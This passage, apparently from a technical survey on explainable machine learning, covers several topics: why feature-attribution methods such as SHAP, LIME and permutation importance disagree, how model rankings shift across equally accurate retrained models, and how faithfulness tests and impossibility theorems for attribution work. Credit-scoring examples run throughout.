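|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| SHAP | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Permutation importance | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

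The model uses x₁ only to decide which of the other two features to return. Partial dependence gives x₁ no importance, while permutation importance ranks it equal to the others. When the inputs are limited to those with x₁ above zero, the model always returns x₀, and all three methods give x₀ an importance of 0.33 and the other features 0.

Laberge and colleagues find such regions with a decision tree called an FD-Tree. Each question in the tree splits the data into groups where the model is closer to additive, rather than into defaulters and other borrowers. The algorithm measures the remaining interactions either by how poorly an additive function approximates the model or by how much partial dependence and permutation importance disagree. In the example, it split the data at x₁ = 0.02, very close to the true boundary.

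On six real datasets, the regions increased agreement between explanations of random forests and boosted trees. Laberge and colleagues used samples of 600 records because the method combines every sampled record with every other, one feature at a time. At that sample size, a loan model with 20 features would require about 7 million predictions. The researchers repeated the procedure with five random seeds because different samples can produce different regions.

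GRANITE, the method of Herbinger and colleagues, extends this approach to disagreements caused by correlation. It can search for regions where features are nearly independent, so that marginal and conditional masking give similar results. Herbinger and colleagues tested it on hourly bicycle rentals in 2011 and 2012, with ten features describing the time and weather. The table shows how much disagreement remained for boosted trees, as a percentage of the disagreement over the whole dataset:

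| Methods compared | Cause of disagreement | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE and partial dependence | interactions | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Permutation importance and its pure counterpart | interactions | 42% | 16% | 6% |
| M plots and partial dependence | correlation | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Conditional and ordinary permutation importance | correlation | 26% | 6% | 3% |

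The results for a neural network and a random forest were similar. Herbinger and colleagues used training data to find the regions and test data to measure disagreement, so the reduction is not just an artifact of the training sample. But the algorithm selects regions that make the methods agree, and agreement alone does not show that an explanation is useful.

The regions were also easy to understand in this case. Over the whole dataset, the average curve for the hour of the day mixed two patterns. Splitting the data by working day separated them. Rentals peaked in the rush hours on working days and in the afternoon on other days.

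Regions work less well when one feature's effect changes gradually with another. If the effect of temperature on rentals changes smoothly with the hour, a tree may need many narrow regions to keep that effect nearly constant within each. GRANITE can instead keep interactions between pairs of features and remove only those involving three or more. With the bicycle data, this required only one split, by working day, and a separate map for each type of day showed the joint effect of hour and temperature.

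GRANITE's memory use also grows with the square of the number of records, so Herbinger and colleagues used 1,000 to 2,000 records to find the regions. They handled interactions and correlations in separate runs. GRANITE could reduce interactions and correlations together, but full agreement between explanation methods might then require too many regions to read.

Restricting the data to a region also changes what the scores measure, as the four-feature model shows. Among inputs with X₂ = 1 and X₃ = 1, the model is 3X₁ + 1 + 2X₄, and X₁ and X₄ are independent. Every method in the earlier table then gives scores of 3, 0, 0 and 2. They add up to 5 instead of 8 because the average prediction in this region is 3 instead of 0. X₂ and X₃ score 0 because they don't vary within the region.

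The regional scores alone omit part of the explanation. If a bank compared a refused applicant only with other people who had a recent delinquency, the delinquency would score 0 even if it was the main reason for the high risk. To explain the refusal fully, the bank would also have to tell the applicant which region they were in and how that region's average risk compared with the average for all borrowers.

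### Grouping features together

Another remedy keeps all the data but scores some features jointly. In the four-feature model, X₁ and X₂ can form one group and X₃ and X₄ another. Because the two groups don't interact and aren't correlated with each other, the first scores 3 and the second scores 5, whether the masking is marginal or conditional and whether the effect is pure, partial or full. Unlike the regional scores, the group scores add up to the original 8 points.

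Laberge and Ahmad (2026), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, prove that interactions between groups of features cause disagreement among methods that include SHAP, LIME, occlusion and Integrated Gradients. Because of the same interactions, different explanations score best on different measures of faithfulness. If there are no interactions between groups, a single explanation is optimal by every such measure.

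The four-feature model shows why the measures conflict. With marginal masking, removing X₁, X₂ or both lowers the prediction by the same 3 points. A test that removes one feature at a time supports scores of 3 and 3, while a test that removes both supports scores that add up to 3. No pair of scores can satisfy both tests. For the two groups, removing the first lowers the prediction by 3, removing the second lowers it by 5, and removing both lowers it by 8, so scores of 3 and 5 satisfy both tests.

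Laberge and Ahmad use this result to choose groups that reduce disagreement, for tabular data and for images, where the groups are patches of pixels. But larger groups give less detailed explanations, and a single group containing every feature would produce perfect agreement while explaining nothing. In slides about the method, Laberge and Ahmad ask how to interpret a group's contribution.

A plot can show how the features in a small group act together. For X₁ and X₂, it would show that raising X₁ increases the prediction when X₂ is +1 and lowers it when X₂ is −1. The joint effect of five features cannot be plotted so simply. An applicant who learns that payment history, credit use and the age of the credit file together added 20 points to their risk still does not know which of them to work on.

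## Equally accurate models with different explanations

The last three sections compared different explanation methods applied to the same model. A single method can also give different explanations for models that predict equally well. For example, a bank that retrains its loan model every few months may give refused applicants different reasons after each retraining, even if the new model is as accurate as the last and the explanation method stays the same.

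### From one importance score to a range

Breiman illustrated the Rashomon effect with three regression equations, each using five of 30 available variables. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations may have close to the lowest error. An analyst who reports only the best equation presents its five variables as the important ones, although a slightly worse equation might leave out most of them.

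Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici proposed reporting a range instead, in *All Models Are Wrong, but Many Are Useful* (2019). They begin with the Rashomon set:

R(ε) = {f in F : E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(f*)] + ε}

Here F is a class of models, L is the loss, f* is a reference model, such as the best one found, and ε is the tolerance. The reliance of a model f on feature j, written MRⱼ(f), is the feature's permutation importance, measured as the rise in error. Model class reliance is the range of this quantity over the Rashomon set:

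MCRⱼ(ε) = [min MRⱼ(f), max MRⱼ(f)], over all f in R(ε)

Suppose two credit bureaus each give half of all borrowers a good score and half a bad one, and they agree about 98 per cent of borrowers. When they agree, their score correctly predicts whether the borrower will repay. When they disagree, each is right half the time. Model A uses only the first bureau's score and model B only the second's:

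| | Error rate | After shuffling the first score | After shuffling the second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 50% | 1% |
| Model B | 1% | 1% | 50% |

If the class contains only these two models, the range for each score is 0 to 49 percentage points. The lower end shows that a good model can predict well without that score if it has the other one. A lower end well above zero would mean that every good model relies on the score, and an upper end near zero would mean that none does.

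The range also depends on which models the analyst allows. Suppose the bureaus always agreed and the model predicted +1 or −1 by adding w times the first score to (1 − w) times the second. The model would be right for every value of w, but shuffling the first score would raise its average squared error by 2w². The importance of the first score would therefore range from 0 to 2 if w had to lie between 0 and 1, and would have no upper bound if w could take any value.

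### Why no ranking fits every good model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that a ranking of correlated features cannot have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives feature j a higher importance than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- Complete: for any two features, the ranking puts one above the other, with no ties.

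"Complete" here has nothing to do with the completeness of attributions, which concerns what the scores add up to.

To prove this, suppose model f gives j a higher importance than k, and model f′ does the opposite. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is stable, it also puts j above k for f′, but to be faithful to f′ it has to put k above j, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if the ranking puts k above j.

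The theorem assumes only that two such models exist, as A and B do in the example. It follows almost immediately, because one fixed order cannot match two opposite ones. Its practical importance depends on how often good models order features differently. Caraker and colleagues argue that such differences are unavoidable if two correlated features play interchangeable roles in the data and a partly random training algorithm treats them alike. Each order then occurs half the time, and switching to conditional masking doesn't help.

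Two features can be strongly correlated and still keep the same order of importance across equally accurate models. In data from the lender LendingClub, a borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions and always ranked higher.

### How often the order changes

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed, and ranked each model's features by their average absolute SHAP values. They called a dataset unstable if it had any two features with a correlation above 0.5 that more than 10 per cent of the models ranked in the opposite order from the other models. Fifty-two datasets (68 per cent) were unstable, including 35 per cent of those with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent of those with 20 or more.

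A dataset counts as unstable if it has one unstable pair, which may consist of two minor features. The paper's introduction says that the most important feature changes in 68 per cent of datasets, but the survey did not measure this. The researchers consider 68 per cent conservative because 20 models are too few to detect many borderline pairs. However, chance can also inflate the figure. A pair whose less common order has a probability of 5 per cent still has a 7.5 per cent chance of counting as unstable, and a dataset with many features can contain hundreds of correlated pairs.

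A simulation of 10,000 loan applications comes closer to what an applicant would experience. The features included five correlated kinds of income, such as salary, bonus and overtime. For 43 per cent of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason depended on which of 25 retrained models was used. Salary and bonus swapped most often. A refusal letter can list up to four reasons, so some of these swaps would not change its contents, but the top two reasons also varied between models for 72 per cent of the refused applicants.

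### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. The analyst trains about 25 models with different random seeds, averages each feature's importance over them, and reports a tie when the averages are too close to separate. The test for a tie is

Z = |average difference| / (s/√M)

where M is the number of models and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two features' importance across the models. A value below 1.96 counts as a tie. Here is an invented example with five models:

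| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 9 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 6 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 6.6 |

Income ranks higher in three models and the debt ratio in two. The difference averages 0.4 with a standard deviation, s, of 2.8, so Z is 0.32 and the features tie. The researchers also give a formula for the number of models needed to keep the order of two averages from flipping more than 5 per cent of the time, which is 2.71 s² divided by the squared average difference, or about 130 models here.

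Training and explaining 25 models takes about 25 times as much computation as one. The researchers suggest starting with five and adding more only when the order of two features is in doubt, which they estimate would require about 12 models on average. In the German Credit data, the order of job type and telephone ownership flipped 40 per cent of the time with single models and never with averages of 25.

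Some pairs of features require averaging far more models. In a dataset on breast tumours, the perimeter and the area of the largest cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98. Their order flipped 45 per cent of the time with single models, 30 per cent with averages of 25 and never with averages of 50. But the researchers had trained only 50 models, so they probably had only one average of 50 and nothing to compare it with. Their own formula gives about 120 models for this pair.

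A more basic drawback is that the average describes the models training tends to produce, rather than the one the bank uses. If the bank's model is a lasso regression that kept income and dropped the debt ratio, an average over many such regressions could still rank the two equally. Caraker and colleagues suggest that a refusal letter could list income and the debt ratio as joint main factors, but this would be accurate only if the bank's own model used both. For debugging a model in use, they recommend that model's own SHAP values, with a warning about instability.

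### Differences between types of model

Retraining with a new seed produces another model of the same type. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared models of different types on 24 datasets, using four tree ensembles (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest) and a logistic regression. Thackshanaramana measured the rank correlation between each pair of models' SHAP scores on the test cases for which all five predicted the same class (about 68 per cent), making 93,510 comparisons.

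The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. Over a third of all comparisons were below 0.5. The three boosted models agreed most closely with one another, at 0.71 to 0.73, while the random forest's correlations with them were about 0.6. A further experiment added neural networks and a second linear model:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share of comparisons below 0.5 |
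|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 49% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 47% |

Neural networks' explanations matched one another only slightly more than they matched those of other model types, so model type matters much less for neural networks. Thackshanaramana attributes this to the networks' random starting weights and training order.

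Trees and linear models differ partly because trees can represent interactions between features and a plain linear model cannot, however much data it has.

The size of the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement is less certain. The logistic regression was about 3 percentage points less accurate than the trees, so with a strict tolerance it would not belong to the same Rashomon set. Two models that predict the same class can also give very different probabilities. Thackshanaramana computed the trees' scores with TreeSHAP and the regression's with KernelSHAP, two methods that can treat absent features differently. With LIME, on five datasets, the gap was only 0.08, compared with 0.26 for SHAP. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximations, but using two versions of SHAP may also have inflated the larger one.

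Another experiment trained every model on the same data. XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. Thackshanaramana calls this the study's central result. However, Caraker and colleagues found that XGBoost ignores the seed unless it samples rows or columns, which it does not do by default. The correlation of 1.000 may therefore come from comparing identical models.

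The explanations often differ in their most prominent features. In census data on income, Thackshanaramana examined 200 people for whom XGBoost and logistic regression made the same prediction. The models' lists of top three features differed for 199 of them. XGBoost's lists mostly contained marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's mostly contained education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might therefore flag the logistic regression model and pass the XGBoost model.

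### A fault in the explanations or a gap in the evidence

Some researchers treat this instability as a defect. If the reasons in a refusal letter depend on a random seed, the applicant has little cause to trust them. A scientist who uses one model to identify the key predictors of a disease may find that the predictors change when a colleague retrains it. Caraker and colleagues say that published rankings of the tumour measurements are artefacts of the seed, though each is faithful to the model that produced it.

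Another view is that the explanations are correct and vary because the data are compatible with several different models. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) take this view in *Rashomon in the Streets*. They trained boosted trees and neural networks to predict a car's actions in real driving scenes. All 100 tree models and 32 of the 116 networks came within 5 per cent of the best performance and were kept. The explanations of these models differed significantly, and the researchers suggest that this ambiguity is inherent in the problem.

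A control experiment by Caraker and colleagues supports the second reading. They explained one fixed neural network 20 times, using KernelSHAP with a different random background sample each time, and 11 per cent of feature pairs were unstable. When they explained 20 separately trained networks, 87 per cent of pairs were unstable. The perimeter and area of the nuclei never changed order for the fixed network but did so 40 per cent of the time across networks. Most of the instability therefore came from differences between the models. Some can also come from the data used to compute the explanations. In an experiment with XGBoost, 37 per cent of pairs were unstable when each model had its own test set, compared with 23 per cent when all the models shared one.

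Which reading is right depends on the question. An engineer who asks how the bank's current model works needs an explanation of that model, and the explanation should change if retraining changes how the model works. The auditor in the census example may also have found a real difference between the two models. But someone who asks which factors predict default in general cannot rely on one model, because another that fits the data equally well might give a different answer. Reporting a tie or a range would be more accurate than reporting one model's answer. The refused applicant's case falls between these two. The reason in the letter may be true of the bank's model, but the bank had no strong grounds for choosing that model over another that would have given a different reason.

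*Position: Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) presents the choice among equally accurate models as mostly an advantage. Without losing accuracy, an analyst can select a model that is fairer, or one whose predicted risk never falls as late payments increase. Rudin argues that some of the good models are also likely to be simple.

### Importance across the whole Rashomon set

Several methods extend model class reliance. In 2020, Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin proposed plotting every good model as a point whose coordinates are its reliance on each feature. In the two-bureau example, models A and B would be at (49, 0) and (0, 49), which shows that a model can drop one score by relying on the other. Separate ranges of 0 to 49 would not show this, nor would an average of 24.5 for each score. In 2023, Gabriel Laberge and colleagues proposed ranking one feature above another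 only when the good models agree on the order.

The Rashomon Importance Distribution, which Jon Donnelly and colleagues introduced the same year, also accounts for chance variation in the data. It randomly resamples the dataset many times, finds the good models for each resample, and combines their importance scores into a probability distribution for each feature.

All of these methods consider only the variables in the dataset. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, try to allow for unmeasured ones, such as income in a dataset that leaves it out. Among people with the same income, the best possible model needs only the measured features, though it may be a different model at each income level. The analyst sets an upper limit on how large the error of any of these models could be over the whole dataset. A Rashomon set with that error limit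 then contains all of them, and the importance of feature j lies in the range

[min Φⱼ(f) − τ − α, max Φⱼ(f) + τ + α]

Here Φⱼ(f) is the importance of feature j to model f, and the minimum and maximum are over the enlarged Rashomon set. The margin α covers the error from estimating importance on a limited sample. The margin τ covers how much a feature's importance could differ between people with different values of the unmeasured variable.

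Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four datasets in which they had hidden a variable that affected the outcome. The ranges contained the true importance at least 80 per cent of the time, as intended, but only with all the corrections. They supplied the true error limit and the true τ, which an analyst would have to guess. They also used decision trees with at most three levels and eight features, because finding every good model is slow. Researchers can now list or approximate the Rashomon set for small trees, scoring systems and additive models, but not for most neural networks.

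In a credit dataset from the company FICO, the percentage of an applicant's accounts with a balance seemed important when it was the only feature. Once Donnelly and colleagues added other features, the range of its possible importance included zero, but a risk score that banks buy from outside agencies remained important to every near-optimal tree. The best tree misclassified about 29 per cent of applicants. When the researchers raised the error limit to 32 per cent to allow for unmeasured variables, the range for the risk score also extended to zero, even with τ set to zero.

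They conclude that features applicants would understand better could easily replace the purchased score. The calculation shows only that the data cannot rule this out. To find out, a bank would have to collect features such as income and check whether a model that used them was just as accurate without the score.

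## Testing whether an explanation is right

A bank can check a predicted default against what the borrower later does, but it has no record of the true explanation for a prediction. If SHAP ranks income first and LIME ranks card use first, an analyst has to test them indirectly, usually by working out what would happen if an explanation were right and checking whether it does. For example, removing the top feature might be expected to lower the predicted risk by a large amount.

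### Randomising a network's weights

A heatmap should depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the trained weights of image networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and recomputing the heatmaps after each step. Randomising the weights removes what the network has learned, so the heatmap should change greatly. If it barely changes, the method cannot help anyone debug the network.

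The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The maps from the two failing methods hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes without using a trained model. Such a map can look convincing because people expect a bird detector to respond to the outline of a bird.

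For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, a bird was still visible in the maps, and the maps were still similar to the originals on measures that ignored the signs of the scores. When the researchers included the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately.

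In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, although the labels were now unrelated to the digits.

Passing the weight test is weak evidence that an explanation is right, because random noise passes too. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that noise gets close to the best possible result on SSIM, one of the similarity measures in the original study. The gradients of ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps explain why gradients did well on the test.

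Failing the randomisation test is not conclusive either. Randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, and if those do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot make the lake affect the output. A faithful heatmap should then give the lake a low score both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues also ran a test that covers parts of the image with a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better in this test than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, roughly the reverse of their ranking in the randomisation test.

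*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the result also depends on the images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so maps for an untrained network and a trained one may both highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built a task from pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only the espresso determined the label. Plain gradient and guided backpropagation maps both highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but covered both photographs for an untrained one, so guided backpropagation passed the test. They conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

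Researchers still use the randomisation test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary check. It reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 between the maps that SplitLRP, one of its own methods, produced before and after a network's last three layers were randomised. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits the similarity measure SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues.

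*qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a medical image model with a built-in explanation and shows how much the choice of measure matters. After full randomisation, the explanation had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original, which suggests almost no change. But the top 10 per cent of image patches in the two explanations overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity tends to be high for any two smooth maps without negative values.

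Researchers can also randomise the image instead of the network. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), randomising the weights changed the heatmaps moderately or strongly, but shuffling an image's pixels changed most gradient-based heatmaps only slightly. The study also found that heatmaps for larger networks were not consistently better at locating the object. Localisation is an imperfect test too, because a network may really be relying on the background.

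### Deleting and inserting features

If an explanation correctly identifies the features that matter, removing them should change the prediction. In a deletion test, an analyst replaces the highest-scoring features first and records how quickly the model's output falls. In an insertion test, the analyst starts from an empty input, such as a grey image, and restores the features in the same order. The result of each test is the area under the curve of outputs, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

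Some explanations only name a few features, without scores. Shanklin and colleagues discuss two measures for these, where s is the model's output, x the input and R the set of named features:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

A low value is good for sufficiency, and a high value is good for comprehensiveness. Suppose a model predicts a 10 per cent risk of default. A recent delinquency, a bankruptcy or both raise this to 70 per cent, and heavy card use adds another 10 points. An applicant has all three, and two explanations each name one reason:

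| Reason named | Risk with only this feature | Sufficiency | Risk without this feature | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent delinquency | 70% | 10 | 80% | 0 |
| Heavy card use | 20% | 60 | 70% | 10 |

Delinquency is the better explanation by sufficiency, but card use is better by comprehensiveness. Removing the delinquency doesn't change the model's output because the bankruptcy has the same effect.

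A third measure, infidelity, applies to numerical scores φ:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

Infidelity is the average squared error from using an explanation's scores to predict how random changes to the input will change the model's output. If features interact, the scores with the lowest infidelity depend on which changes the analyst tries, as in the earlier model with four features.

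Shanklin and colleagues regard none of these measures as the true one and recommend justifying three choices for each use: which inputs to compare, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They apply this approach to a procedure that a US bank proposed for refusal letters, which ranks possible lists of reasons by their average Shapley value against a baseline. The legal setting supports some of the procedure's choices but does not settle others.

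The result of a deletion test also depends on what replaces the deleted features. Picard and colleagues ran the test on more than 15 attribution methods for the image network ResNet-50, using over 2,000 photographs. The ranking of the methods changed substantially depending on whether the replacement was noise, a single colour, shuffled pixels or something else. Insertion rankings were more stable across 11 replacements, but this is because the insertion test mostly rewards methods for quickly making the images less unfamiliar to the network. The methods reached 80 per cent of their insertion score while the images were still very unlike natural photographs.

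None of the tested replacements removed the information without making the image unnatural. With most of them, the network confidently predicted a class even when the whole image was filler. Picard and colleagues propose generating a filler image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. This improves the trade-off, but each network needs its own filler.

A method can also do well on such tests without explaining anything. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong heatmap that can outperform leading methods on existing measures. It highlights the entire image except one corner pixel, so keeping only the highlighted part barely changes the prediction. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that directly optimises the insertion and deletion curves. A high score on those curves is therefore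 not independent evidence that the method's explanation is right. The paper also uses other measures and two kinds of replacement.

For tabular data, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, shift one feature at a time and check whether the prediction responds as the scores imply. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those with errors within 15 per cent of the lowest:

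| Check | House prices: SHAP | House prices: LIME | Wine quality: SHAP | Wine quality: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top feature moved the prediction less than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Low-scoring feature still had a noticeable effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Ratio of the top two scores did not match the ratio of their effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Both methods did far better than random scores, but the size of a score poorly predicted the size of an effect. Spieker and colleagues point out that an explanation can fail the check without being faulty. SHAP, for instance, estimates contributions relative to a baseline rather than the effect of a small shift.

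### Removing features and retraining

In a deletion test, the network's output may fall only because the network has never seen images with missing pixels. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a test that avoids this problem, called ROAR (remove and retrain). ROAR replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The more accuracy falls, the more informative the removed pixels were. The researchers repeated the training five times for each explanation method and each share of pixels removed.

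On artificial data the test worked as intended. When the useless features were ranked first, accuracy did not fall until 75 per cent of all features had been removed and the informative ones began to go. On photographs, many popular methods did no better than a random ranking of pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found something similar on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. When the researchers removed pixels according to Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation or a version of SHAP, accuracy held up until 70 per cent of the pixels were gone, though Grad-CAM did much better than these methods.

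Part of Grad-CAM's advantage may come from its smooth maps. The 2021 paper also describes a new attribution method, whose ROAR results improved after the researchers blurred its maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and a related test, ROAD. This is probably because neighbouring pixels contain much the same information. If a test removes scattered pixels, a new network can still learn from their neighbours, but removing a solid patch takes out the neighbours too.

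Retraining also takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal with three repeats, which required 120 training runs. It left out the much larger ImageNet dataset because the test would have taken too much computation.

A more basic objection is that ROAR evaluates new models. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that the results therefore reflect which features are informative in the dataset more than they reflect the model being explained. For example, if two credit bureaus' scores are nearly identical, an explanation that correctly names the one the bank's model uses would not score well on ROAR, because a retrained model could use the other.

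### Data with known answers

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by building a task with a known answer, as Yona and Greenfeld did with their paired photographs. Others generate data from a formula, train a model on it and check whether an explanation method recovers the formula. Both approaches work only if the model has learned the intended rule. Yona and Greenfeld's network classified about 77 per cent of its test pairs correctly, so it must have responded to something else on some images.

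Even when the formula is known, researchers must still decide what counts as a correct score. In simulations by Koenen and Wright, how well the plain gradient did depended on whether its scores were compared with each feature's contribution or with a list of the features that mattered. A method that succeeds on simple simulated data may also fail on a bank's records, where dozens of features are correlated.

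### Whether explanations help people

Other tests measure what people can do with an explanation. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal asked people to predict a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations from one of five methods. LIME clearly helped with tabular data, and explanations that used typical examples helped people predict the effect of changing an input. The study found little clear evidence that the other methods helped. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict how useful it was.

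Understanding a model better does not always lead to better decisions. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), ran experiments with 3,800 participants, mostly on predicting apartment prices. People who saw a small model with visible weights were better at predicting its outputs but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The same year, a study led by Gagan Bansal found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

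*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and providing explanations made no significant difference.

Studies like these test whether an explanation is useful, not whether it is faithful to the model. A loan officer might make good decisions with a simplified, partly false explanation and be unable to use a faithful one that is twenty pages long.

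### What a complete and linear score leaves open

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that a positive SHAP score does not reliably show that raising the feature would raise the prediction, and that a score of zero does not reliably show that the feature is irrelevant. Many people make both inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the trial's outcome.

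The problem already appears with one feature. By completeness, a single feature's score has to be

φ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

This depends on the height of the curve at x and on its average height, but not on its slope at x. Suppose equal numbers of borrowers use 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of their credit, and an applicant uses 50 per cent. Four invented models predict these risks:

| Credit in use | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Average | Applicant's score |
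|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8% | 16% | 24% | 26% | 26% | 20% | +4 |
| Model B | 14% | 28% | 24% | 20% | 14% | 20% | +4 |
| Model C | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% | 14% | 20% | +4 |
| Model D | 34% | 24% | 24% | 24% | 34% | 28% | −4 |

If the applicant cut their card use to 30 per cent, the predicted risk would fall under model A, rise under model B and stay the same under model C, yet the score is +4 for all three. Models C and D make identical predictions for card use between 30 and 70 per cent, but their scores are opposite because their predictions differ for borrowers far from the applicant.

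The theorem extends this to models with many features. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score is the same as if its own function were the whole model. Take any input, any feature, any distance δ and any two ways in which the output might vary as that feature moves by up to δ. Someone sees only the attribution scores and has to decide which of the two behaviours the model has. For every complete and linear method, and for every rule for making this decision,

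specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct decision across all models in the class that have the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the same for models that have the second. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem has two main conditions. Some of the baseline has to lie more than δ from the input, as it does when the baseline is the training data. The class of models also has to include models that have either behaviour near the input and follow straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not, and their scores do reveal the slope. The proof adjusts the distant pieces until two models with different local behaviour get the same score, as with models A and B, so any rule that uses only the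 scores must treat both models alike.

The proof covers the usual version of SHAP, which uses marginal masking. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional masking but have not proved it. The no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues implies that an explanation must fail in some neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is stronger in one respect, because the failure can occur in the neighbourhood the user cares about.

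Some later papers misstate the result. Caraker and colleagues write that it shows completeness and linearity "cannot coexist", but SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and the theorem is about methods that have both. Sarpong and Commey wrongly describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. An incompatibility arises only under more conditions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that completeness and linearity conflict with a strong form of symmetry if features that don't affect the model must also score zero.

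The theorem applies only to methods that have both properties. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a method that scores the components of language models. Adding the same number to all the scores changes nothing the method computes, so their sum has no meaning and the method is not complete. The theorem therefore does not apply to it, but its scores could still be wrong.

A worst-case theorem does not show how often the scores mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 test cases per network. For each feature, they made 20 copies of the test case, shifting that feature by up to 10 per cent of its range. They then checked whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and whether the output was unusually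 sensitive to the feature.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not reliably, and no method did much better than guessing on images. The experiments defined correct answers locally, which favours methods that examine small changes. They therefore show that SHAP's scores are poor guides to what a modest change would do, but not that SHAP fails to divide up a prediction.

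An analyst who wants to know this can query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model whose output changes by at most L per unit of change in a feature. To find out whether moving one feature by up to δ can change the output by ε, the analyst tries n random values. This never raises a false alarm, and it finds a real effect with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

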